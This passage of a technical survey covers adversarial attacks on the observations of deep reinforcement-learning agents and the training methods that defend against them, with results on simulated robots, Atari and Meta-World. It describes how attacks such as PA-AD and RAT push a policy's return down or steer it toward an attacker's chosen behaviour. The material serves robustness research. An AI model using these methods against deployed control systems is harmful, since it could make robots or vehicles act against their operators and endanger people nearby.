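| Walker2d (0.05) | 4472 | 3007 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7117 | 5486 | 1836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5687 | 5261 | 1759 | 268 | −872 |

On HalfCheetah and Ant, RS nearly stopped the robot, whereas SA-RL made it run backwards, which is why the returns under SA-RL are negative.

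Part of SA-RL's advantage may come from extra attempts. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers per victim with different settings and reported the most damaging one, while RS had 30 attempts. This could account for some of the narrow margins on Hopper and Walker2d, but it is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 1,100 points on Ant.

SA-RL also did more damage to victims trained to resist attacks. One such victim on Ant had a return of 3412 under RS and 2511 under SA-RL, so an evaluation without SA-RL would have overrated its robustness. But the trained attacker does not always come close to the optimum. RS did more damage than SA-RL in five of the 28 combinations of task and training method in the paper's full results, so SA-RL did not find the strongest attacker in those cases.

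A more basic limit on SA-RL is the size of the observation, because the attacker has to output one number for every input value. This is manageable for 111 sensor readings, but Sun and colleagues point out that it becomes intractable for images. Their attack, PA-AD, avoids this problem by learning only which way to push the victim's actions.

### When the victim learns too

A defender would like the policy that does best against its own strongest attacker:

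$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb E_{s_0}\big[V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s_0)\big]\quad\text{with}\quad \nu(s)\in B(s).$$

Here $V^{\pi\circ\nu}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ when it acts on the observations that $\nu$ supplies, and the average is over starting states $s_0$. The victim's weights are now the upper-level variable, and finding the best attacker is the lower-level problem.

The average over starting states matters more in an SA-MDP than in an ordinary MDP, where one policy is best from every state. The 2020 paper shows that an SA-MDP may have no such policy. Its counterexample has three states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99, and the attacker can again make any state look like any other. The ordinary optimal policy has a value of 100 from every state without an attack and 0 with one. A policy that chooses at random has a value of 50 with or without an attack, because it ignores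 what it observes. Always taking the first action has a value of 0 from one state and 100 from the other two. No policy is best from every state, so the designer has to decide how much each starting state counts.

Even against a fixed attacker, the victim's problem is harder than the attacker's, because the victim's latest observation may be false. Earlier observations can then help it infer its true state. In the grid with traps, Zhang and colleagues computed a policy with a small memory that almost cancelled out the attack.

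Simply mixing attacks into training can produce a policy that performs badly even when it is not under attack. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2020 with an older attack that steers the victim towards observations with low estimated values. On Hopper, ordinary PPO reached a return of 3168. A policy trained with the attack active for half of the steps reached 174 when evaluated without an attack, and one trained with it active throughout reached 6.

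They instead proposed SA-PPO, which penalises the policy for the largest change in its action distribution that any allowed perturbation can cause. A theorem supports the penalty by showing that the loss of value under the strongest attacker is at most a constant times that change. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the constant was wrong and corrected it to $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The correction is only about 1% at $\gamma=0.99$. The guarantee is weak with either constant, so the case for the penalty rests on experiments. At this $\gamma$ the corrected constant is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$, while two returns can never differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if perturbations shift less than 1% of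 the action probability.

### Alternating training

In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues again trained victims against attacks, this time with SA-RL as the attacker. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), performs one PPO update of the victim with the attacker fixed, then one PPO update of the attacker with the victim fixed, and repeats. This applies the alternating shortcut for min-max problems to two policies. They also gave some victims an LSTM, a type of network with a memory of earlier inputs, to help them cope with unreliable observations.

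They trained 21 victims for each method and task and reported the one with median robustness. In the table, the first number is the return without an attack and the second is the lowest return under six attacks, including SA-RL.

| Victim | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 7117 / −660 | 5687 / −872 |
| SA-PPO | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 3632 / 3028 | 4292 / 2511 |
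| ATLA, no memory | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 5417 / 2170 | 4894 / 33 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5766 / 2485 | 5612 / 716 |
| ATLA, LSTM and penalty | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 6157 / 4806 | 5359 / 3765 |

ATLA without memory was less robust than SA-PPO, which uses a simpler penalty, on all four tasks. The paper's text states that ATLA beat SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but this contradicts the paper's own figures. Adding memory made ATLA more robust on every task, although an LSTM trained without attacks was about as fragile as ordinary PPO. Combining ATLA, memory and the penalty did best on every task.

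Ant, which has by far the largest observation at 111 inputs, shows why the combination helps. ATLA with an LSTM kept a reward of only 716, and adding the penalty raised this to 3765. The likely explanation, which Zhang and colleagues also give, is that the penalty makes the network less sensitive to small input changes, while training against a planner corrects bad strategy. Sensitivity is probably the larger problem on Ant because the attacker has so many inputs to exploit.

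Alternating descent-ascent can cycle even on simple functions, but Zhang and colleagues report that ATLA reliably converged on these tasks. On three of the four, it needed 5 million training steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026) describes a similar alternation for a spacecraft, in which the adversary first degrades the landing policy and the policy then learns to counter it. According to *Taming the Adversary*, an adversary that applies forces can learn faster than the policy it opposes and make training unstable. Andam and colleagues generally prefer penalties because training an attacker requires extra episodes.

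### Why worst-case training gets stuck

Robust policies often do worse than ordinary ones when nobody attacks them. SA-PPO's return on HalfCheetah, for example, was about half that of ordinary PPO. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, argue that this loss comes largely from the training process. They restrict the attacker to perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged, which excludes the three-state counterexample above. Some of the same researchers had already proved that, under this restriction, a single policy is optimal both with and without an attack. In theory, then, ordinary training and worst-case training have the same best solution.

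Worst-case training, which Li and colleagues call ARPO, solves the max-min problem by gradient steps on both sides. On Ant, it produced a policy that was hardly affected by attacks but ran poorly. That policy earned 1709 without an attack and 1648 under the worst of six attacks, compared with 5381 and −3107 for ordinary PPO.

The proposed explanation is that training against a strong attacker can get stuck at a poor policy, because gradient methods stop at any point where no small change improves the objective. A strong attacker lowers the objective slightly for robust policies and a great deal for fragile ones, which can leave valleys between robust policies. Suppose a timid gait earns a reward of 20 normally and 18 under attack, a skilled gait earns 100 and 90, and every gait in between is fragile, earning about 60 normally but only 5 under attack. Ordinary training can climb from 20 through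 60 to 100, but worst-case training stays with the timid gait because it would first have to go down from 18 to 5.

Li and colleagues show that this happens in a toy problem with two states and two actions, where about a third of starting policies end up at a poor solution. For MuJoCo the explanation is plausible but less certain, because nobody can map the objective of a full neural policy. ATLA's results also complicate this explanation, because its victims kept much more of their ordinary return (4894 on Ant even without memory) although it addresses the same max-min problem. ATLA's attacker gets only one update per round, so it may be weaker during training. If so, the trouble depends on both the objective and how thoroughly the lower level is solved.

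### BARPO: a different objective for the attacker

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, BARPO (bilevel ARPO), gives the attacker a different goal:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{s_0}\big[V^{\pi_\theta\circ\nu^*}(s_0)\big]\quad\text{with}\quad \nu^*(s)\in\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The victim still maximises its return under attack, but the attacker now tries to change the victim's actions as much as possible, whether or not the change is harmful. The MAD attack has the same objective, and it did far less damage than SA-RL in the earlier experiments. BARPO replaces an attacker that plans ahead with a weaker, short-sighted one, in the hope of leaving fewer valleys.

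Because the two levels no longer share an objective, Danskin's theorem does not apply and the exact gradient is the full hypergradient. Li and colleagues leave out its second term by treating the perturbation as fixed during each update of the victim.

Theoretical support for the KL objective is also limited. Li and colleagues prove that when an attacker takes a few small gradient steps to lower the victim's value, the damage is at least proportional to the KL divergence it causes. This does not imply that maximising the divergence causes much damage.

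The experiments are more persuasive. The first number is again the return without an attack, and the second is the lowest return under six attacks, which here include both SA-RL and PA-AD. The full version of BARPO also includes some ordinary training on unperturbed observations.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3081 / 79 | 4662 / 336 | 5048 / −213 | 5381 / −3107 |
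| ARPO | 2101 / 1001 | 2095 / 1270 | 1412 / 1079 | 1709 / 1648 |
| BARPO, full version | 3684 / 1340 | 4732 / 2699 | 4837 / 3181 | 5024 / 2825 |

BARPO's worst-case return was higher than the next best method's on every task, by between 4% and 154%. The comparison covered SA-PPO and two other penalty methods but not ATLA. The results also varied a lot between episodes. On HalfCheetah, the worst-case return was 3181, with a standard deviation of 1593.

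Two further comparisons separate the effect of the new attacker from that of the added ordinary training. Without the ordinary training, BARPO still beat ARPO on every task. Its returns without an attack were 75% to 156% higher, and its worst-case returns were 61% to 209% higher on three tasks but only 4% higher on Hopper. Li and colleagues also added ordinary training to ARPO, which raised its unattacked return on HalfCheetah from 1412 to 4997, slightly above BARPO's. Ordinary training alone can therefore recover most of the lost performance. But the full version of BARPO had almost three times the worst-case return of ARPO with ordinary training on HalfCheetah and more than twice on Ant, so on those two tasks training against the short-sighted attacker gave better protection, even against attackers that plan.

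## PA-AD: separating the plan from the perturbation

SA-RL becomes impractical when the victim sees images, because the attacker must output a value for every pixel. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) reports that an observation in Atari video games, a standard test bed, has more than 6,000 values. The same games have at most 18 actions. Sun and colleagues built their attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), around this difference. A learned "director" decides how the victim's behaviour should change, and a gradient-based "actor" then looks for a perturbation that causes it.

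### From perturbed observations to perturbed policies

A victim that sees $\hat s$ in place of $s$ behaves exactly as a different policy would if it saw $s$ correctly. If $\nu$ is the attacker, that other policy is

$$(\pi\circ\nu)(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid\nu(s)).$$

In effect, the attacker chooses a new policy for the victim from the reachable set, which is the set of policies that some perturbation within the budget can produce. Qiaoben and colleagues frame the attack the same way.

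The reframing splits the attacker's problem in two. The damage from a false image depends on both the victim's network and the game, but once the change in action probabilities is fixed, only the game matters. The attacker has to learn about the game by trial and error, whereas it can get gradients directly from the network.

Sun and colleagues also prove that the attacker can ignore most of the reachable set. In any one state, the victim's action probabilities are a point, and the budget makes a region around that point reachable. The outermost boundary consists of the reachable policies that the attacker cannot push any further from $\pi$ in the same direction, in any state. Formally, $\pi'$ is on the boundary if no reachable policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

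$$\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)=\pi'(\cdot\mid s)+\theta\,\big(\pi'(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

for any state $s$ and any $\theta>0$. The theorem states that at least one of the strongest attacks lies on this boundary.

The proof changes the policy in one state at a time. If two policies differ only in that state, the value of every state under a mixture of them is a ratio of two linear functions of the mixing fraction, so it can only rise, only fall or stay constant as the fraction grows. An earlier result shows that the values of all states move in the same direction. If a strongest attack stops short of the boundary in some state, moving from the victim's original probabilities to the attacked ones cannot have raised the value, or the attack would not be the strongest. Continuing along the same line therefore cannot raise it either, so the attacker can move to the boundary without raising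 the victim's value.

### Why short-sighted attacks can miss the strongest one

A game with two decisions illustrates the theorem. The agent first chooses whether to stop, for 6 points, or to continue to a pair of doors, one worth 10 points and the other worth nothing. The victim continues with probability 0.8 and then picks the good door with probability 0.9, for an average of 8.4 points. Suppose the budget lets the attacker move the first probability anywhere between 0.6 and 1, and the second anywhere between 0.3 and 1. The theorem leaves only the four corners to check:

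| | Good door with probability 0.3 | Good door with probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continues with probability 0.6 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Continues with probability 1 | 3 | 10 |

The strongest attack makes the victim continue every time and then steers it towards the empty door.

Sun and colleagues use a game like this in their proof that short-sighted attacks can miss the optimum. For an undisturbed victim, continuing is worth 9 points and stopping is worth 6. An attack that makes the best action less likely therefore makes the victim less likely to continue, and the average falls only to 4.2. With two actions, an attack that makes the worst action more likely does the same, and so does one that minimises the expected $Q$ value. An attack that changes the probabilities as much as possible could push either way, since 0.6 and 1 are equally far from 0.8. As in the walkway example, the mistake is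 to ignore later interference, which reduces the value of continuing to 3 when the attack is in place at the doors.

For attacks on the best action, the proofs show that in some games no solution of the attack's objective is a strongest attack. For the other types of attack, they show only that some solutions are not strongest attacks. Qiaoben and colleagues give a grid-world example of the first case, in which the best and worst routes share a move, so an attack that always discourages the best move also blocks the worst route.

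### The director and the actor

Against a victim that chooses its actions at random, the director outputs a direction $d$ with one number per action. These numbers add up to zero, because the action probabilities must still add up to 1. The actor then solves

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \big\|\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big\|\quad\text{with}\quad \pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\ \text{parallel to } d,$$

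which pushes the victim as far as possible in that direction. If the victim always takes its highest-scoring action, the director simply names a target action, and the actor tries to raise that action's score above all the others. For motor commands, the director outputs a target command and the actor brings the victim's output as close to it as the budget allows.

Training follows the same loop as SA-RL, except that the director outputs $d$ instead of a perturbation and the actor then uses the victim's gradients to find $\hat s$. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the director on records of the form $(s,d,-r,s')$.

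The saving is in the size of the learned output:

| Victim | SA-RL outputs | PA-AD's director outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Atari agent, random choice among 18 actions | Thousands of pixel values | 18 numbers that add up to zero |
| Atari agent, always the top action | Thousands of pixel values | One of 18 actions |
| Ant (simulated robot) | 111 numbers | 8 numbers |

The director still has to process the whole image, and it depends on an actor that needs the victim's weights, whereas SA-RL can treat the victim as a black box. Sun and colleagues suggest building the attack on a surrogate when the weights are unavailable, but their optimality result does not cover that case. They consider PA-AD more useful to defenders, who can inspect their own policies.

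PA-AD is a nested problem but not a min-max one, because both levels serve the attacker. At the upper level, the director minimises the victim's return, and at the lower level, the actor maximises the push in direction $d$. Because these objectives differ, a gradient method for the upper level would need the full hypergradient. Reinforcement learning avoids this calculation by treating the actor as part of the director's environment. The director tries a direction, observes the reward and adjusts, so its training accounts for the actor's response without differentiating through it, but this takes many episodes.

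### What "optimal formulation" guarantees

Sun and colleagues say that an attack has an optimal formulation if every exact solution of its objective is a strongest attack, and they prove that PA-AD has one. For a victim with a stochastic policy, the proof uses the boundary theorem, which says that some strongest attack lies on the boundary, and the fact that the actor can reach every boundary point if the director gives it the right direction. The proof for a deterministic victim doesn't need the theorem, because the director can specify any action that the budget can produce and the actor will find a perturbation that produces it. SA-RL also has an optimal formulation, so any advantage of PA-AD over SA-RL has to come from its problem being easier to solve.

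In practice, neither level gets an exact solution. Reinforcement learning may settle on a poor director. The actor's constraint is also hard to enforce, so for random victims the implementation replaces it with a bonus for pointing the right way:

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \big\|\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big\|+\lambda\cos\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,d\big).$$

Sun and colleagues used $\lambda=1$. With this value, a push of length 0.1 in exactly the right direction scores 1.1, while a push of length 0.9 that is 73 degrees away from that direction scores about 1.2, so the actor selects the second. The director can partly compensate because it learns from what the victim does, but there may be no direction that leads this actor to the strongest attack. The actor also usually takes only a single FGSM step. The optimality theorem does not cover this version, and Sun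 and colleagues acknowledge that it may lose the guarantee.

The small-scale checks of PA-AD are encouraging. In MountainCar, a driving task with two state variables and a lowest possible return of −200, PA-AD reduced the victim's return to −199.45, while SA-RL reduced it only to −128 with the same training. In Pong, the result stayed between −18 and −20 as $\lambda$ varied from 0.2 to 5.

The PA-AD paper describes its MuJoCo attacks as using the target-action version, which needs no $\lambda$, but Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) report in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the original code used the $\lambda$ objective there as well. The PA-AD paper's $\lambda$ test supports this, since its Ant and Walker2d results at $\lambda=1$ are identical to the main results.

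### Results on Atari

Sun and colleagues attacked victims trained with DQN or A2C, in 13 combinations of game and algorithm. PA-AD left the victim with the lowest score in all 13. The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes for six of these combinations, with budgets on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Game (victim, budget) | No attack | Best short-sighted attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
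| Boxing (DQN, 0.001) | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong (DQN, 0.0002) | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner (DQN, 0.0005) | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest (DQN, 0.0005) | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Breakout (A2C, 0.0005) | 356 | 74 | 353 | 44 |
| Tutankham (A2C, 0.001) | 258 | 134 | 260 | 71 |

In Pong, −21 is the worst possible score. SA-RL had almost no effect in most of these games, although it had as many training steps as PA-AD. The short-sighted attacks need no training, whereas each DQN attacker trained on 5 million frames, nearly as many as the 6 million its victim had. In Seaquest, that training gave almost no improvement over the best short-sighted attack.

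The budgets are very small. The one for Pong is about a twentieth of one grey level on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Saving the perturbed frame as an ordinary image would round the change away, so the attacker must be able to alter the numbers just before they enter the network. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents are so fragile partly because DQN training does not encourage a wide gap between the scores of different actions. In a side test with a budget of 0.005, PGD forced a chosen output on a Pong agent in every attempt, but succeeded in only 15% of attempts on a CIFAR-10 classifier of similar design.

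A test on agents trained to resist attacks measures the value of planning more cleanly, because every attack used the same solver, 30 steps of PGD. One RoadRunner agent scored 39,102 without an attack. At a budget of 3/255, the best short-sighted attack lowered its score to 9,808, and PA-AD lowered it to 1,366. On another agent, trained for the game BankHeist, no attack had a noticeable effect at 1/255. Its developers had certified that, in more than 98% of cases, no perturbation within that budget could change its action, so a planner could influence very few of its actions.

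### Results on simulated robots

PA-AD did more damage than SA-RL on three of the four MuJoCo tasks from the SA-RL experiments. The table also includes an attack by Qiaoben and colleagues that separates planning from perturbation in a simpler way. It first trains a policy to earn as little reward as possible, ignoring the perturbation budget, then uses PGD to make the victim imitate that policy.

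| Task (budget) | SA-RL | PA-AD | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 636 | 160 | 112 (budget 0.07) |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 1086 | 804 | −30 (budget 0.15) |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | −660 | −356 | −315 |
| Ant (0.15) | −872 | −2580 | −841 |

The abstract's statement that PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks does not hold for HalfCheetah. PA-AD's largest lead over SA-RL is on Ant, which has the most inputs by far.

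In the two-stage attack, the planner gets no feedback on which actions the budget can produce, whereas PA-AD's director learns this by trial and error. This feedback seems to matter a great deal on Ant and very little on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The Walker2d budgets are too different to compare. The comparison is rough because Sun and colleagues report the best of 50 attackers, while Qiaoben and colleagues report the median of five.

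PA-AD is also easier to train than SA-RL. Sun and colleagues tried 216 hyperparameter settings for each method on Walker2d. About a fifth of the PA-AD settings brought the return below 2000. Only one SA-RL setting did, and most SA-RL settings left the return above 4000. Training on Ant took 3.76 hours with PA-AD and 4.88 hours with SA-RL. Part of this advantage comes from PA-AD's actor, which produces strong perturbations from the first episode, so an untrained PA-AD attacker behaves much like the MAD attack, while an untrained SA-RL attacker only adds noise.

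Later tests are less favourable to PA-AD. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that, against an Ant victim trained with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, SA-RL lowered the return from 6583 to −1953 and PA-AD only to −1047. PA-AD also does badly on robot manipulation tasks, for which other researchers designed RAT, the next attack.

Andam and colleagues ran the largest re-test, attacking six kinds of robustly trained victims on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Each victim faced 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 RS attackers. The short-sighted RS attack did the most damage in 10 of the 18 victim-task pairs, SA-RL in seven, and PA-AD in one, where it led by less than 8 points. These tasks have at most 17 inputs, so PA-AD has little chance to benefit from its smaller search space. Andam and colleagues also found that the PA-AD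 settings that worked best against one defence were seldom the best against another, so an evaluator who reuses old settings may overrate a new defence.

Results reported under the name PA-AD are not always comparable. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on agents that use a learned model of their world, tests a "PA-AD" baseline that has no actor. The baseline's network outputs the perturbation directly, as in SA-RL.

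### PA-ATLA: training against the new attacker

PA-AD exposed weaknesses in policies that had looked robust. On Ant, it lowered the worst-case return of the best ATLA victim from 3765 to 220.

Sun and colleagues then replaced SA-RL with PA-AD in the alternating training scheme and called the result PA-ATLA. Each cell gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under five attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD.

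| Victim | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3705 / 856 | 4487 / 1042 | 3632 / 2512 | 4292 / −1296 |
| ATLA, LSTM and penalty | 3291 / 1232 | 3842 / 1224 | 6157 / 2576 | 5359 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 3449 / 1529 | 4178 / 2248 | 6289 / 3840 | 5469 / 2986 |

PA-ATLA had the highest worst-case return on every task. It beat ATLA on all four with at most half the training steps, by 2403 to −18 on Ant. But each method protects best against the attacker it trained with. Under SA-RL, PA-ATLA's returns were slightly lower than ATLA's on every task, and on Hopper its lowest return came from SA-RL. The gain on Atari was smaller. In BankHeist at a budget of 3/255, a PA-ATLA agent scored 757 under PA-AD, against 644 for an agent trained with the SA-PPO type of penalty and 284 for an ordinary one.

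Andam and colleagues got more mixed results when they trained each method for 2 million steps with the same small network. PA-ATLA without the added penalty had worst-case returns of 1934 on HalfCheetah, 615 on Hopper and 1624 on Walker2d. The penalty alone reached 3796, 1129 and 401, so it did better on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

PA-ATLA was also the slowest method timed on HalfCheetah. It took almost four times as long as ordinary PPO and 1.8 times as long as ATLA with SA-RL. Most of that time was spent collecting experience, during which the actor has to compute a new perturbation at every step. HalfCheetah's observation has only 17 numbers, so the director's smaller output does not make up for the extra work.

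## RAT: steering a policy toward a chosen behaviour

SA-RL and PA-AD both minimise the victim's return, but an attacker may want to cause a specific behaviour instead. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that collects coins. Lowering its return only keeps it away from the coins, whereas the attacker may want it to walk into a bomb. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) describes an attacker who makes a self-driving car slow down at one crossing to cause a traffic jam. The delay might hardly affect the car's reward, so an attack that only minimises the return might not cause it.

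RAT trains an attacker to steer a policy toward a chosen behaviour. Like PA-AD, it solves a bi-level problem that is not min-max, but it optimises the upper level with an approximate hypergradient instead of trial and error.

### Learning what the attacker wants

It is hard to write a reward function for a behaviour such as dancing. RAT therefore learns the reward from comparisons. Someone looks at two short segments of behaviour, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and says which is better or calls a tie. A reward model $\hat r$ scores every state and action, and the predicted probability that $\sigma^0$ wins is

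$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)} .$$

For example, if the scores add up to 2 in the first segment and 1 in the second, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 0.73. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels.

RAT then trains an intention policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ to maximise this learned reward, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that also gives the policy a small bonus for acting randomly. The intention policy controls the robot directly, without a victim or a perturbation budget, so it provides an example of the desired behaviour in every state. SAC also learns values $Q(s,a)$, the learned reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the intention policy afterwards.

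The attacker is a separate network, as in SA-RL, but it is trained to make the victim act as the intention policy would. A third network, the weighting function, sets how much each state counts in the attacker's training. RAT trains all three networks at the same time.

### The two objectives

Let $\nu_\phi$ be the attacker with network weights $\phi$, and let $h_\omega(s)$ be the weight that the weighting function, with parameters $\omega$, gives to state $s$. As before, $\pi\circ\nu_\phi$ is the victim's behaviour under attack. The lower-level problem is to minimise

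$$L(\phi,\omega)=\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[h_\omega(s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big((\pi\circ\nu_\phi)(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{int}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

over $\phi$, where $\mathcal D$ is the replay buffer, a store of states from earlier episodes. This is a weighted average of the distance between what the victim does and what the attacker wants it to do. Its gradient passes through the victim's network, so RAT is a white-box attack.

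The upper level chooses $\omega$ to make the resulting attacker $\phi^*(\omega)$ as good as possible:

$$\min_\omega J\big(\phi^*(\omega)\big),\qquad J(\phi)=\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi\circ\nu_\phi}\big[\mu\log(\pi\circ\nu_\phi)(a\mid s)-Q(s,a)\big].$$

This is the loss that SAC uses to train the intention policy, but applied to the attacked victim. It is low when the victim takes actions with high $Q$ values. The number $\mu$ sets the size of the bonus for randomness.

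The two objectives are closer than they look. An intention policy that has fully adapted to its $Q$ values chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\mu)$. Substituting this into $J$ gives

$$J(\phi)=\mu\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big((\pi\circ\nu_\phi)(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{int}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]+\text{constant},$$

which is the lower-level objective with equal weights. In that case no weighting can beat equal weights, provided the attacker solves the lower level exactly. The weights are also irrelevant if the budget lets the attacker match the intention policy in every state, since every distance is then zero. The weighting function can therefore help only while the intention policy lags behind its $Q$ values, or when the search for the attacker is incomplete. Both are normal during training, but neither leaves much room for a large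 gain at the end.

Neither objective accounts for what the budget will allow at later steps. The $Q$ values assume that the intention policy acts from the next step onwards, but the attacker will still have to act through the victim. Qiaoben and colleagues' two-stage attack has the same limitation.

### The one-step hypergradient

The weighting parameters $\omega$ do not appear directly in $J$, so the direct term of the hypergradient is zero, as in the earlier example with $F=(v-1)^2$. The hypergradient comes entirely from how the attacker responds to a change in the weights.

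Bai and colleagues approximate this response by unrolling a single gradient step. Write $g(s)$ for the gradient, with respect to $\phi$, of the KL divergence in state $s$. One step of size $\eta$ on the lower-level problem gives

$$\phi^+(\omega)=\phi-\eta\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D}\big[h_\omega(s)\,g(s)\big].$$

The new attacker is now an explicit function of $\omega$, and the chain rule gives

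$$\nabla_\omega J\big(\phi^+(\omega)\big)=-\eta\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(\nabla_\phi J(\phi^+)\cdot g(s)\big)\,\nabla_\omega h_\omega(s)\Big].$$

The dot product is positive if a step that brings the victim closer to the intention policy in state $s$ also lowers the upper-level loss. Gradient descent on $\omega$ then tends to raise the weight of that state. If the product is negative, the step raises the loss, and the state's weight tends to fall. Suppose the attacker has only two parameters and $\nabla_\phi J=(2,1)$. A state with $g=(1,0)$ has a product of 2 and gains weight, while a state with $g=(-1,1)$ has a product of −1 and loses weight.

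The state weights enter the step linearly, so the formula needs no second derivatives or matrix inverse. However, it measures only the immediate effect of changing the weights. As is usually the case with short unrolling, it misses any benefit from a state that appears only after many updates.

### What the convergence theorems promise

Bai and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure. They assume that $J$ is smooth, with a gradient that changes at a rate of at most $K$, and that the gradients of both objectives never exceed some bound $\rho$. For a run of $T$ updates, the attacker's step size is $\min\{1,c_1/T\}$ and the weighting function's step size is $\min\{1/K,c_2/\sqrt T\}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The first theorem then states that

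$$\min_{1\le t\le T}\ \mathbb E\Big[\big\|\nabla_\omega J(\phi_{t+1}(\omega_t))\big\|^2\Big]\le O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt T}\right),$$

so at some point in a long run the hypergradient is close to zero. According to the second theorem, the gradient of the lower-level loss with respect to $\phi$ also tends to zero.

A zero gradient marks a stationary point, which may be a poor local solution. Even the best solution would only be the closest imitation of the intention policy, so RAT, unlike SA-RL and PA-AD, has no guarantee that an exact solution would be the strongest attack.

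The step sizes weaken the theorems further. The one-step hypergradient contains the factor $\eta$, which is at most $c_1/T$. If the other factors stay bounded, the hypergradient shrinks as $T$ grows even if the weighting function learns nothing, so the first theorem holds almost automatically. In the second theorem, each attacker update changes $\phi$ by at most $c_1\rho/T$, so the total change over $T$ updates is at most $c_1\rho$ however long the run, and the attacker may stop far from a stationary point. The proof in Bai and colleagues' full version needs step sizes whose sum grows without limit, but these add up to at most $c_1$. The theorems also do not account for changes in the intention policy, which RAT trains alongside the attacker.

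Bai and colleagues state a lemma that the strongest attacker for a learned reward is the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP, as in SA-RL. Yamabe and colleagues point out that the lemma came without a proof, and they supply one. But RAT does not solve that MDP, because its attacker imitates the intention policy instead of maximising the learned reward. The lemma therefore supports running SA-RL with the learned reward, not RAT's own method.

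### Results on Meta-World

The main tests use Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with victims trained with SAC for a million steps. In the "manipulation" tasks, the attacker tries to make the arm move an object to a place far from the intended one, and succeeds if the object ends up within 5 cm of the attacker's goal. In the "opposite" tasks, the attacker tries to make the victim do the reverse of what it learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it.

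For a fair comparison, Bai and colleagues had SA-RL and PA-AD maximise a reward model learned from as many preference labels as RAT used. They also ran "oracle" versions with the true rewards. A script with perfect knowledge of the task supplied the labels, so these results do not show how well RAT works when human labellers make mistakes. The table gives attack success rates for four of the eight tasks in each set.

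| Task | PA-AD, learned reward | PA-AD, true reward | SA-RL, learned reward | SA-RL, true reward | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Manipulation* | | | | | |
| Door Lock | 3.5% | 4.5% | 39.5% | 76.5% | 87.0% |
| Window Close | 0.5% | 0.0% | 23.5% | 99.0% | 72.5% |
| Drawer Close | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 57.5% | 76.0% |
| Faucet Close | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 66.5% | 91.0% |
| *Opposite* | | | | | |
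| Door Lock | 10.0% | 9.5% | 2.0% | 8.0% | 99.0% |
| Window Close | 55.0% | 38.5% | 20.0% | 63.0% | 99.0% |
| Drawer Close | 79.0% | 88.5% | 63.0% | 81.0% | 92.0% |
| Faucet Close | 32.0% | 19.0% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 96.0% |

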